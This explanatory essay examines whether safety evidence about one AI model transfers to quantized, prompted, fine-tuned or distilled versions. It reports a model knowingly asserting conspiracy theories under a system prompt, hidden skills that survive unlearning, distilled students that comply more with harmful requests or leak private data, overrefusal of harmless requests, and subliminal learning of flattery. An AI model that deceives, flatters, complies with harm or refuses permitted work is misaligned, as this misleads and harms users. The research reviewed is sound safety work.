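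Kadadekar also studied the models' internal activity, where researchers can often find a direction that distinguishes requests a model will refuse from those it will answer. In every quantized version Kadadekar examined, this direction had a similarity above 0.97 to the original's, where 1 means identical. Yet some of these versions had stopped refusing most harmful requests. An evaluator who checked only whether the direction was preserved would have approved them.

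Quantization had a smaller effect on refusals of harmful medical requests in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), which tested five models at three levels of precision. At 16 bits, the models' refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, and no change in precision made as much difference as the choice of model. Two models still became substantially less safe at four bits, including Meditron-7B, whose refusal rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%. Kadadekar's worst case, a loss of 68 points, is larger than the gap between the safest and least safe models in this study. The two sets of results may differ because of the models, the rounding methods or the requests. Quantization can also make a model refuse more, as *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, so a hospital cannot correct for it by assuming a fixed loss of safety.

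### One set of weights, two products

Developers also change X on purpose, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic announced the newest pair in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the two again share one underlying model.

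The company's safety tests of the previous pair show how much a system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message, can matter. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and counted the responses that did not help with the harm. These made up 94.67% of responses without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one Anthropic wrote for its own chat website, so the share of harmful responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. A hospital that used the same weights without that prompt could not rely on the 0.47% figure.

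System prompts can also make a model less honest. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model asserted conspiracy theories, such as that the moon landing was faked, more readily than its recent predecessors did when a system prompt steered it to. It did this even though it wrote in its reasoning that the claims were false. Evidence that a set of weights is honest under one prompt may therefore not hold under another, even if both prompts come from legitimate customers.

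The outer safeguards are separate programs that can change which weights produce the answer. When classifiers in Fable 5 detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company's inference from Mythos 5's alignment to Fable 5's is sound for the other sessions. In a session with a fallback, the user also needs evidence about Opus 4.8.

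For Fable 5.1, Anthropic repeated its alignment audit with the classifiers and fallback models switched on. Several scores became slightly worse because a less aligned model sometimes took over the conversation. But that model was also less able to help with serious harm, so the whole system may still have been safer. Only a test of the whole system could reveal this trade-off.

Safeguards can change after a model's release, too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, trained a few weeks after launch, that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. A service can also switch models without telling its users. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that the rules for distributing requests among servers can send requests to a different version while the original file stays unchanged.

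### When copies acquire pasts of their own

Tools and memory make copies differ even if their operators set them up identically. A copy connected to the hospital's database can delete a record that a copy without tools could only recommend deleting. Some systems also let a model keep notes between sessions. When Anthropic let Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 keep notes in files while playing the card game *Slay the Spire*, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

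Suppose two hospitals start with identical copies, and one copy writes in its notes that Dr Lee always approves early repeat prescriptions. Six months later, that copy may approve one without asking, while the other still asks. Their behaviour differs because their pasts differ, but this is consistent with the equation because the notes are part of X. Someone who has read the notes does not also need to know how they came to be there. However, the laboratory's tests began with empty notes, so they provide less evidence about each copy as its notes grow.

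Further training changes W itself. If a hospital trains its copy on its own patient letters, the original's test results become part of the new model's history. They are still evidence about the new model, but only to the extent that the training did not change the relevant behaviour.

If the original and a chance duplicate received exactly the same further training under exactly the same conditions, they would also end up with the same new weights. Training software usually keeps running averages of its recent adjustments to each weight and uses them to choose the next adjustment, so these averages must match too. Developers often leave them out of the file they release, so a hospital that resumes training from that file will get slightly different weights from a laboratory that kept the averages.

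## Can two models behave alike and still differ because of their histories?

Two exact copies share every weight, but a hospital may also have to compare models whose weights differ and whose test answers match. Such models can be alike in three ways. They may give the same outputs on every tested input. They may compute the same function, which means giving the same outputs on all possible inputs. Or they may respond the same way to further training, so that they would still behave alike after learning from the same new data.

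Models that compute the same function can still learn differently. For example, suppose two tiny models each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. Model A's weights are both 1, while model B's are 2 and 0.5. Both models return any number unchanged, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Suppose both are then trained to output 2 when the input is 1. Ordinary training changes each weight by the learning rate (which sets the size of the steps) times the error times the other weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises both of A's weights to 1.1 and its output to 1.21. The same step changes B's weights to 2.05 and 0.7 and raises its output to 1.435, so B moves about twice as far towards the target.

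### A skill that the outputs no longer show

Developers sometimes use a process called unlearning to try to remove a dangerous skill from a finished model. Ideally, the resulting model would behave exactly like one that never had the skill. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that behaved this way would really have lost the skill in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using Korean as a harmless stand-in.

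Researchers built language models with about 100 million weights each, using a scaled-down version of the Gemma 2 design. They trained one on about a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, called the oracle, only on the English. Then they trained two students to reproduce the oracle's probabilities for every next token, on both English and Korean text. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students' divergence from the oracle fell almost to zero, so the bilingual model now predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never been trained on it.

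Finally, they trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training. They repeated the test with ten learning rates, since someone trying to recover a skill would choose whichever worked best. At every rate, the formerly bilingual student learned Korean much faster than the other two models. The student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. A second experiment, which used models with about 300 million weights and tested multiplication and division instead of Korean, had the same result.

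The formerly bilingual student more likely relearned Korean faster because something specific to Korean survived in its weights than because it had more training in total. More training might make a model quicker to learn anything, but the other student also processed Korean and English text while imitating the oracle, and it relearned no faster than the oracle did.

Another of their experiments supports this. An ordinary unlearning method needed only ten training steps to cut a model's accuracy at multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while its accuracy at addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. A little further training brought the lost skill back. Lee and colleagues then damaged such models by replacing each weight with a mixture of its old value and random noise:

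new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × noise.

The researchers repaired each damaged model by training it to match the outputs of the undamaged one, and then tried to restore the skill. The skill returned more slowly when α was larger. The difference was noticeable at an α of only 0.2 for Korean, but took about 0.55 for arithmetic. All the models in each series had learned the forbidden skill and then imitated the same outputs, but they differed in how much of the old weights remained and therefore in how much repair they needed.

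If a laboratory plans to release a model's weights, testing its outputs gives only weak evidence that a dangerous skill is gone, because anyone who downloads the weights and has some relevant text may be able to restore the skill with a little further training.

### Traces of the order of learning

The bilingual model had trained on something that the oracle had not. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) asks whether two networks end up the same if they train on the same things in a different order. His networks classify scanned handwritten digits. Each pair started from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order. Before this shared phase, Mutlu reset the running averages that the training software keeps, so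 only the weights carried over the effects of the earlier training.

He counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Within 10,000 updates, 16 of 20 pairs had matched. He then compared the networks' internal activity using centred kernel alignment, or CKA, a relative of the representational similarity analysis described earlier. For one layer of one network, he recorded the activity that each of 2,000 test images produced and subtracted the average. The products of these activity vectors, taken two at a time, form a table K that shows how alike the layer makes each pair of images. The other network gives a table L. Then

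CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional, which happens when one network's activity is a rotated or uniformly enlarged version of the other's. Mutlu averaged the CKA of two layers and subtracted the average from 1 to get a "history score", which would be 0 for networks with the same internal geometry.

The matched pairs had an average history score of 0.139, and the networks in a pair gave different answers for about 3% of images. After all 10,000 updates, the networks were wrong on about 1.4% and 1.5% of images on average, but they still disagreed on 2.7%. Those figures imply that they made most of their mistakes on different images, so two hospitals that each bought one of the networks because they were equally accurate would get mostly different errors.

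More training on the same data did not remove the difference. In a separate experiment with five pairs, the average score was 0.153 after 10,000 common updates and 0.190 after 50,000. Five pairs are too few for Mutlu to conclude that the score was rising, but it clearly was not falling towards zero. The effect also appeared when both early tasks contained all ten digits, upright in one and turned on their sides in the other.

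The networks stored much the same information whichever order they learned in. Mutlu froze them and trained a new, simple classifier on each one's internal activity. The classifiers' accuracies differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average with 500 labelled examples per digit, and by 0.58 points with 50. The order of learning had some effect on how much the classifiers could learn from a few new examples, a mild version of what happened with Korean.

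These networks have about 420,000 weights each, thousands of times fewer than a commercial language model. Mutlu also reports no comparison with pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but saw the images in a different random sequence. Such pairs might have scored almost as high, which would mean that the score reflects random differences in training in general, not the order of the tasks.

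Mutlu's training settings may also have helped the traces last. Many developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, but he did not. In the two-weight example, weight decay would pull model B towards model A because it reduces the sum of the squared weights, which is 4.25 for B and 2 for A. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found this effect in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. None of 48 pairs of runs without weight decay agreed on the distances between test inputs, however much data they had, but runs with it agreed reliably once they had 4,096 examples. The results were less clear in more realistic image networks. Weight decay also doesn't always erase a model's history, since Lee and colleagues used it when they trained their language students and the Korean survived.

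A language model's current activity can also carry traces of when the model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a model with a billion weights on six similar sets of facts, one after another. Using a probe of its activity, they could then tell with about 90% accuracy whether the model had learned about a person or thing early or late. The probe also worked for names they had not used to build it.

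### Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody can compare two language models on every possible input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every pixel on the grid.

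One of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from sets of 15, and the software randomly changed the networks behind those pictures to produce the next generation. Nobody had set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to reproduce the picture. They used gradient descent, the ordinary training method, and the two skulls look identical.

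The networks have little in common internally. The skull is nearly symmetric, and the evolved network builds a symmetric pattern in its early layers, then uses it to draw both sides. In the trained network, the activity is patchy and becomes symmetric only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call internals like these "fractured", because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected places, and "entangled", because parts that should be independent affect one another.

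Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time and compared the resulting pictures. In the evolved network, one change opened the skull's mouth and another made it wink, while in the trained network every change distorted the skull in a meaningless way. Because the trained network might have the same orderly features in a rotated form that is harder to see, they looked for such a rotation and also changed many weights together in random directions. The trained network still seemed disorganised.

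They attribute much of this to the order of discovery. Among the evolved skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and only later the skull, so each new feature built on those before it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture. In 2011, Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, one of Kumar's co-authors, used the evolutionary method to target Picbreeder pictures directly, which produced larger, more bloated networks than the originals. This suggests that having a fixed goal matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. But the two skull networks' histories differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of order as Mutlu's comparison does.

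Kumar and colleagues expect fractured networks to be worse at learning new things, because training works by changing weights. This is plausible, but changing a weight by hand differs from training, and they did not train the two skull networks further to see which adapted better.

Kumar and colleagues leave open whether large language models are fractured too. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate methods for the two sums. GPT-4 gets both right. It may have acquired one general method for adding, or its separate methods may cover more cases, and we can't tell which from correct answers alone. They also cite a later analysis of Othello-GPT, the network that tracks the board in a game of Othello. The analysis found that the network updates its record of the board using many narrow rules, some of which apply only to particular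 squares. That record may be accurate, but the network could fail to update it correctly in positions the rules don't cover.

### What behaviour leaves open

In all three experiments, the compared models have different weights. The formerly bilingual student relearned Korean quickly because of what its first training had left in its weights. Let B in the previous section's equation be "the model relearns Korean within 500 steps", and let X include the new training data and settings. Someone who fully understood the student's weights could then predict B without knowing that the student had once been bilingual.

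The results are therefore a reason not to trust behaviour alone, though they are consistent with present computation determining what a model will do. An evaluator who couldn't interpret the weights would have found no sign of Korean in tests of the student's outputs, but its training records would have listed a billion tokens of Korean.

The table sets out what an evaluator would need in order to establish each kind of sameness.

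| Kind of sameness | How to establish it | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on tested inputs | Run both models on the same tests | Other outputs, internals and response to training |
| Same function on all inputs | Test every input, or prove it from the weights | Internals and response to training |
| Same response to further training | Show that the weights and training software are in the same state, or train both models | After trial runs, the response to data that nobody tried |

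Lee and colleagues' students came close to the oracle on the texts they were compared on, but a tiny divergence can conceal a large internal difference. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, explain why. In the last step of a language model's computation, a vector f(x) stands for the text so far and a vector g(y) for each possible next token, and

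probability of y given x ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)).

If two models give every token the same probability after every possible text, and their final vectors vary in enough directions, then those vectors differ only by a fixed stretching and turning of the space. In symbols, f(x) = A f′(x), where f(x) and f′(x) are the first and second models' final vectors for text x, and A is the same matrix for every text.

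Nearly equal output probabilities don't guarantee that two models are alike internally. Suppose two models both begin their reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99.99% of the time. One gives "Sure" a probability of 0.009% and "Why" 0.001%, and the other reverses these. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is only about 0.0002, because it gives unlikely words very little weight, but the models have opposite second choices. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models in which the divergence shrank from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the final vectors stayed almost completely unrelated. These artificial cases show that such differences are possible, but not how common they are.

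Even the exact result leaves a lot open, because it covers only the last layer and the matrix A can stretch the space. Such stretching is why models A and B in the two-weight example learned at different speeds. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly describes the skull networks as equivalent when someone only observes their outputs but different when someone intervenes on them.

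A model's response to further training also depends on running averages kept by the training software. *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (2026) reports that models can behave alike and take the same first learning step, yet diverge later because of hidden differences in these averages. Like the weights, the averages result from past training but are part of the present state.

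### Do different histories lead to the same place?

History would matter much less if training tended to produce the same internals whatever route it took. The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. The main evidence was that more capable models overlap more in which inputs they represent most alike. Researchers have since questioned how far this measure of similarity and others, such as CKA, support the claim.

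Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores between networks can rise simply because the networks get bigger. Wider layers produce higher scores by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled one network's inputs, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and measured how high the scores went when the pairs were unrelated. After this correction, the trend towards similar overall geometry largely disappeared, but the same inputs still tended to be close neighbours in different networks.

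*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a simpler reason for caution. Untrained language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore came from the models' shared design, and training made them less alike. Mutlu's matched pairs had an average CKA of about 0.86, but we can't tell what that number means without a baseline for his own networks.

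However, Shi and colleagues found that the correction can remove or even reverse a trend if researchers first pick the best-matching pair of layers. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers at a fixed depth instead, the correlation stayed positive. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

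They also found that vision and language models agree less about neighbours when the comparison is finer. They took pairs of one vision model and one language model and compared the ten nearest neighbours that each assigned to an image or its caption. Among 256 images, the two lists typically shared 9% of their members. Among 16,384 images, where the ten nearest are much closer together, they shared less than 1%. Chance alone would give about 4% and 0.06% respectively, so the models still agreed far more often than chance, but mostly about broad groupings. Pairs of language models that differed only in their random seed kept nearly the same overlap at every size. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise concludes that networks come to share relations among inputs, not exact distances.

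Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar functions and more similar internals in small artificial tasks. If this trend continues at the scale of commercial models, large models may differ less from one another than the small networks Mutlu and Kumar studied.

On balance, there is good evidence that networks with different histories group ordinary inputs in broadly similar ways. We might therefore expect two competent medical models to represent penicillin as similar to amoxicillin. We have much less reason to expect them to share hidden skills, because these studies compare how models represent ordinary images and text, not how they respond to further training. *Convergence Without Understanding* also found that the agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model determines its answer. Two models could therefore represent a request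 for a stranger's records in much the same way and still respond differently.

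## Does a distilled student keep its teacher's safe behaviour and inner workings?

Developers usually distil a teacher by taking a smaller model that has already had its own pretraining and safety training, and training it further on the teacher's outputs. The student can therefore lose its own safe habits as well as fail to learn the teacher's. A company that trains a small model on a large one's answers about patient records needs to know how often this happens, and whether a student that gives the teacher's answers reaches them in the same way.

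### Students that became less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three small models harder to jailbreak by training them to imitate a safer one, OpenAI's o1-mini. This teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the harmful prompts in a test covering ten languages. The researchers trained the students on o1-mini's answers, mostly refusals, to about 28,000 other harmful prompts. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of weights added to each student, equal to about 0.5% of the total, and left the original weights unchanged. GPT-4o then graded each student's answers to 3,150 test prompts. The table shows the share it judged unsafe.

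| Student | Before distillation | After training on all the answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

When the researchers repeated the training with other seeds, Llama's small rise was within the range of chance. The rises for Gemma and Qwen persisted, with average rates of 19.7% and 8.6%. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of the added ones gave 19.8%. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion weights, also became less safe. The Gemma teacher's rate was 3.1%, so a company that assumed the student had inherited it would have greatly underestimated the student's rate.

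The teacher's answers were probably part of the problem. By an automatic count, about a third of them engaged with the request instead of simply refusing, for example by discussing a controversial piece of history with care or steering a role-play away from harm. Zhang and colleagues suspect that imitating such answers weakened the students' existing refusals. Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started when trained only on the simple refusals. That training set was little more than half the size of the full one, so some of the improvement may have come from training less. Both models still got somewhat worse at school mathematics.

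Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three students on 15,000 ordinary instructions, once with the usual chat template, which marks who is speaking, and once with plain text. The students learned from both the teachers' probabilities and reference answers. All were then tested with the chat template, as real users would encounter them.

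On SORRY-Bench, the Gemma student complied with 16% of harmful requests before distillation, 19% after training on plain text, and 51% after training on the same instructions with the chat template. But the plain-text student also learned less. Its instruction-following score rose from 22.4 to 23.6, while the other student's rose to 30.2.

The researchers also gave the teacher and student different templates. Their figures suggest that the combination of templates matters more than the student's template alone, although they conclude that the student's matters most. Gemma complied with 17% of the requests when only the teacher had the chat template, 18% when only the student had it, and 51% when both did. On a second test, HarmBench, both of the students they tried this on complied more often when the two templates matched than when they differed, whichever template was shared. A company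 could hardly have predicted these differences from its teacher's refusal rate.

### A better teacher does not always make a safer student

If safer teachers reliably produced safer students, a company could at least make its student safer by choosing a safer teacher. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teachers and six students. They used deliberative alignment, a method meant to teach a model why it should refuse a request. Each teacher read a safety policy, reasoned about a request in writing and then answered. The students trained on the reasoning and the answer but never saw the policy.

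Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students were not proportionally safer. Some capable teachers were poor at making particular students safe, even when the two came from the same base model. These differences persisted after a further stage of reinforcement learning. When a student with 14 billion weights trained on the reasoning of a much smaller teacher, with 1.5 billion, its scores on general tests fell by about half.

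The remaining unsafe answers seem to come from what the student retained from before distillation. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that students often gave mostly safe answers to prompts they had failed on a single try. When an answer was unsafe, the student's internal activity was more like that of the same model before distillation. Choosing the answer whose activity least resembled the earlier model's cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. The resemblance doesn't prove that behaviour retained from before distillation caused the unsafe answers, but it helps predict them, and no test of the teacher could have revealed it.

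### When safety did carry over

The clearest success comes from a method in which the student writes text and the teacher corrects it. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher called SafeLM. Its developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting dangerous web pages as safe explanations, refusals and moral lessons. Models trained this way tend to stay safe through later training, but they are expensive to make, and SafeLM is not very capable. The researchers wanted to transfer SafeLM's resilience to an ordinary model of the same size.

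They had the student answer prompts from SafeLM's safety data. At every token of the student's answer, they compared the student's probabilities, p, with the teacher's, q, and trained the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)),

where the sum runs over the student's most likely next tokens v. Suppose the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.3 and "Sorry" 0.7, while the teacher gives them 0.001 and 0.999. The divergence is then about 1.46. Ordinary distillation puts the teacher's probabilities first, and D(q ‖ p) is only about 0.35. The version used here therefore penalises a student much more for considering a reply that the teacher would almost never give.

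This student and an ordinary model then received standard safety training, followed by training on mathematics problems. The mathematics training raised the ordinary model's rate of harmful answers by 11.58 percentage points and the distilled student's by 5.00. The distilled student also averaged 48% on tests of general ability, compared with 27% for its teacher. The method helped larger students from the Llama family too. Output tests alone cannot establish how a model responds to further training, yet this property passed partly from teacher to student.

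Students that trained on text written by SafeLM did worse. A likely reason is that they trained only on good answers and never learned to recover from a bad start. If a student begins a reply with "Sure, the patient's address is", the teacher's text has no example of what should come next. A teacher that scores the student's own writing can make stopping more likely at that point. But the comparison changed two things at once, because the students that trained on SafeLM's text also used the other form of the divergence.

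*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) reports evidence for the same explanation. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student with extra safety instructions that the student didn't see. With the same data, having this copy correct the student's own answers preserved more reasoning ability for a given gain in safety than using an outside teacher or training the student on text the copy had written in advance. Most of the change occurred near the start of an answer, where the model settles on complying or refusing.

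A student can differ from its teacher even when the transfer succeeds. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers made the teacher refuse requests by altering its internal activity. It also refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but its students learned to be safe without this fault. The company would have been wrong to reject such a student for having a useless teacher.

Distillation also doesn't affect all kinds of safe behaviour in the same way, so a single refusal rate would miss most of the differences. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. In one kind of attack, the distilled models leaked private information 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. But the distilled models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the ordinary models refused 0.5%. Tang and Yen (2026),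 in *Imprinting*, found that a teacher's willingness to risk harming people could pass to students while refusal tests showed no consistent difference between them.

### Two tasks inside GPT-2

If a student passes the same tests as its teacher, researchers might hope that their explanation of how the teacher produces its answers also applies to the student. *What Survives Distillation?*, by Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), checks this for GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers, and its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2.

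Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A circuit is a small set of parts like these that together perform a task. Researchers identify a circuit by altering or switching off individual parts and measuring how the model's answer changes. Earlier work had established two circuits in GPT-2 unusually well.

One circuit predicts the indirect object of a sentence. Given "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Some of GPT-2's heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and heads in the last few layers copy the remaining name. The other circuit compares years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Early heads pick out the "32", and later parts raise the probability of larger numbers.

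| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at naming the indirect object | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Accuracy at comparing years | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Probability given to valid years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

A model that guessed between the two names would be right half the time, so the student was systematically wrong. It may favour the name it has seen more often, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test this. They found no head in the student that copied the correct name. The student still wrote fluent text. When predicting the next word of a children's story, it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17.6 equally likely options, compared with 11.5 for GPT-2. These figures show a clear loss of quality, but not that the student had lost one particular skill.

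The student kept 87.7% of its teacher's performance at comparing years, measured by the probability it gave to valid years. The most important comparing head in GPT-2 is in layer 9. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a head in the student's layer 4 that attends to the same words, with an average correlation of 0.945. They propose that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the student's fewer layers, and that the indirect-object circuit needed too many layers. This is a plausible guess, since they studied only two circuits in one pair of models. They also checked only parts of the surviving circuit, not the whole chain from reading the year to choosing the answer.

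A simpler explanation for the head that moved is that DistilGPT-2's developers copied the weights of every other layer of GPT-2 into the student before distilling. The comparing head in layer 9 and its match in layer 4 are both head number 1. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied the same two models on a different task and matched three important heads, each with the same number in both models. With 12 heads per layer, three such matches would happen by chance about once in 1,728 times. The student probably kept these heads from the copied weights rather than rebuilding them by imitating its teacher's outputs.

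DistilGPT-2 began with half its teacher's layers and still lost the circuit for naming the indirect object. The company's student doesn't have that advantage, because it learned only from text.

### The same answer from fewer parts

*Distilled Circuits* tested models on continuing a series of numbers scattered through short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams switched off one attention head at a time by replacing its activity with an average, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct number fell.

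| Job of the head | Fall in GPT-2 | Fall in DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Carrying them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Working out the next number | 35% | 78% |

The student had fewer parts than GPT-2, its teacher, that could partly take over when another part failed. It had also merged the work of two of the teacher's layers into one and dropped a head that detects repeated words. It had no equivalent of the part of GPT-2 that pushed it towards repeating the last number, but that loss was not harmful.

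A larger pair of models showed the same pattern more weakly. Minitron, a student with 4 billion weights, preferred the correct number slightly more strongly than its 8-billion-weight Llama teacher did. But the student had eight parts that each reduced its performance by at least a fifth when switched off, while the teacher had only two. Comparing only the models' answers would have given researchers no reason to suspect this difference. Switching off a part is artificial damage, though, and these experiments don't show how often an unusual prompt would cause a similar failure.

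Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how closely a student works like its teacher. They pair each part of the teacher with the most similar part of the student and calculate

A = average of S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|),

where S is the similarity of the two parts' activity, and I_T and I_S measure how important each is to its own model's performance, from 0 to 1. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and importances of 0.3 and 0.8 would contribute 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45.

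Their results show that such scores can be high even when the student fails the task. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 had an agreement score of 0.92 for naming the indirect object, although Haskins and Adams also found that DistilGPT-2 fails at this task. Most parts of a model probably matter little to any one task. Pairs of unimportant parts match almost perfectly, which raises the average even if the few parts that matter have stopped working.

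The two studies disagree about one of those parts, a head in the teacher that copies the correct name. Haskins and Adams found a loose match in the student, a head with a similar attention pattern that attends much less to that name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also found student heads with similar patterns, but concluded that none of them favoured the correct name. They tested what the heads contribute to the answer, which is better evidence than the shape of the attention pattern.

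### Training the mechanism into the student

If imitating outputs doesn't reliably transfer a mechanism, developers could make the mechanism part of the training target. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) did this in *Circuit Distillation*, with a Llama teacher of 8 billion weights and students of 1 and 3 billion. They used two tasks. The first was to remember where things are. For example, after reading that the keys are in Box C and the phone is in Box A, the model should complete a sentence about what Box C holds with "keys". The second was to work out what a character in a story believes after someone has moved an object without her seeing.

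They started from heads known to matter in the teacher. To find each one's counterpart in the student, they switched off heads in both models and matched those whose loss hurt performance by a similar amount. They then trained only the matched student heads, about 11% to 15% of the total, to reduce

loss = (error on the teacher's answers) + λ × Σ (1 − CKA),

where the sum runs over the matched pairs and λ sets how much their similarity counts. CKA is the measure of similar internal geometry described in the previous section.

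On the box task, the larger student began at 72% accuracy and the teacher scored 85%. Ordinary distillation raised the student to 78%, and circuit distillation raised it to 82%. When the researchers paired the heads at random, accuracy fell to 63%, so the benefit depended on matching the right heads. The gain on the story task was smaller, from 63% with ordinary distillation to 65% with circuit distillation.

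Higher accuracy doesn't show that the mechanism transferred, so they examined the smaller student on new prompts. The average CKA of the matched heads had risen from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after ordinary training. This is weak evidence by itself, since the training rewarded higher CKA. The ranking of the student's heads by importance is better evidence, because it also moved closer to the teacher's, although the formula didn't reward this. The rank correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after ordinary training. Part of the mechanism probably did transfer, but at 0.55 the student was still far from a small version of its teacher.

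The method is hard to apply because the developer needs access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit for the skill and a student that already has a weak form of it. The company with a million answers doesn't have access to the teacher's internals. A laboratory distilling its own model would, but it would still need to find a circuit for something like protecting patients' records, which is a much less clearly defined skill than remembering what is in a box.

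### Which findings to repeat on the student

A developer should measure refusal rates again on every student, even if its teacher is excellent, because the result depends on the student's earlier training, the selection of answers and even the template. The developer should also test the student before distillation, to see whether distillation reduced its refusals. This takes little work, since 200 harmful prompts would draw about six unsafe answers from a model with o1-mini's rate and about 17 from one with the Qwen student's rate. The tests should also cover privacy, harmless requests and decisions that put people at risk, since some of these can improve while others get worse.

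Evaluators who have identified a mechanism in the teacher need to investigate it again in the student, even if the two models give the same answers. They can use the teacher's circuit as a hypothesis about the student, and if the developers copied layers from the teacher, it may even include the right attention head. They still have to switch off that head in the student to see whether the answer changes, and check whether other components can take over its function.

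A probe trained on the teacher usually won't work on the student. It assigns a learned weight to each number in the teacher's internal vectors, and the student's vectors may have a different length or store the same information in another direction. Researchers can reuse the labelled examples to train a new probe with little work, but even a probe that works on the student is weak evidence of what the student will do.

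Budathoki and colleagues measured the direction in each student's activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, before and after distillation. Training with the chat template rotated this direction, leaving a similarity of 0.53 to 0.75 with the original, while training on plain text left it almost unchanged, at 0.97 to 0.99. In the Llama student trained on plain text, harmful and harmless requests were as far apart along this direction as before. However, its compliance rate on HarmBench rose from 12% to 30%, so preserving the separation was not enough to keep the student refusing as often.

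## Can a student pick up teacher traits that its training data do not show?

Experiments since 2025 have found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from training data that show no sign of it, which researchers call subliminal learning. If a teacher sometimes flatters doctors, a company could delete every flattering answer before distilling a student from the rest, and the student might still learn to flatter doctors.

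### A preference carried by numbers

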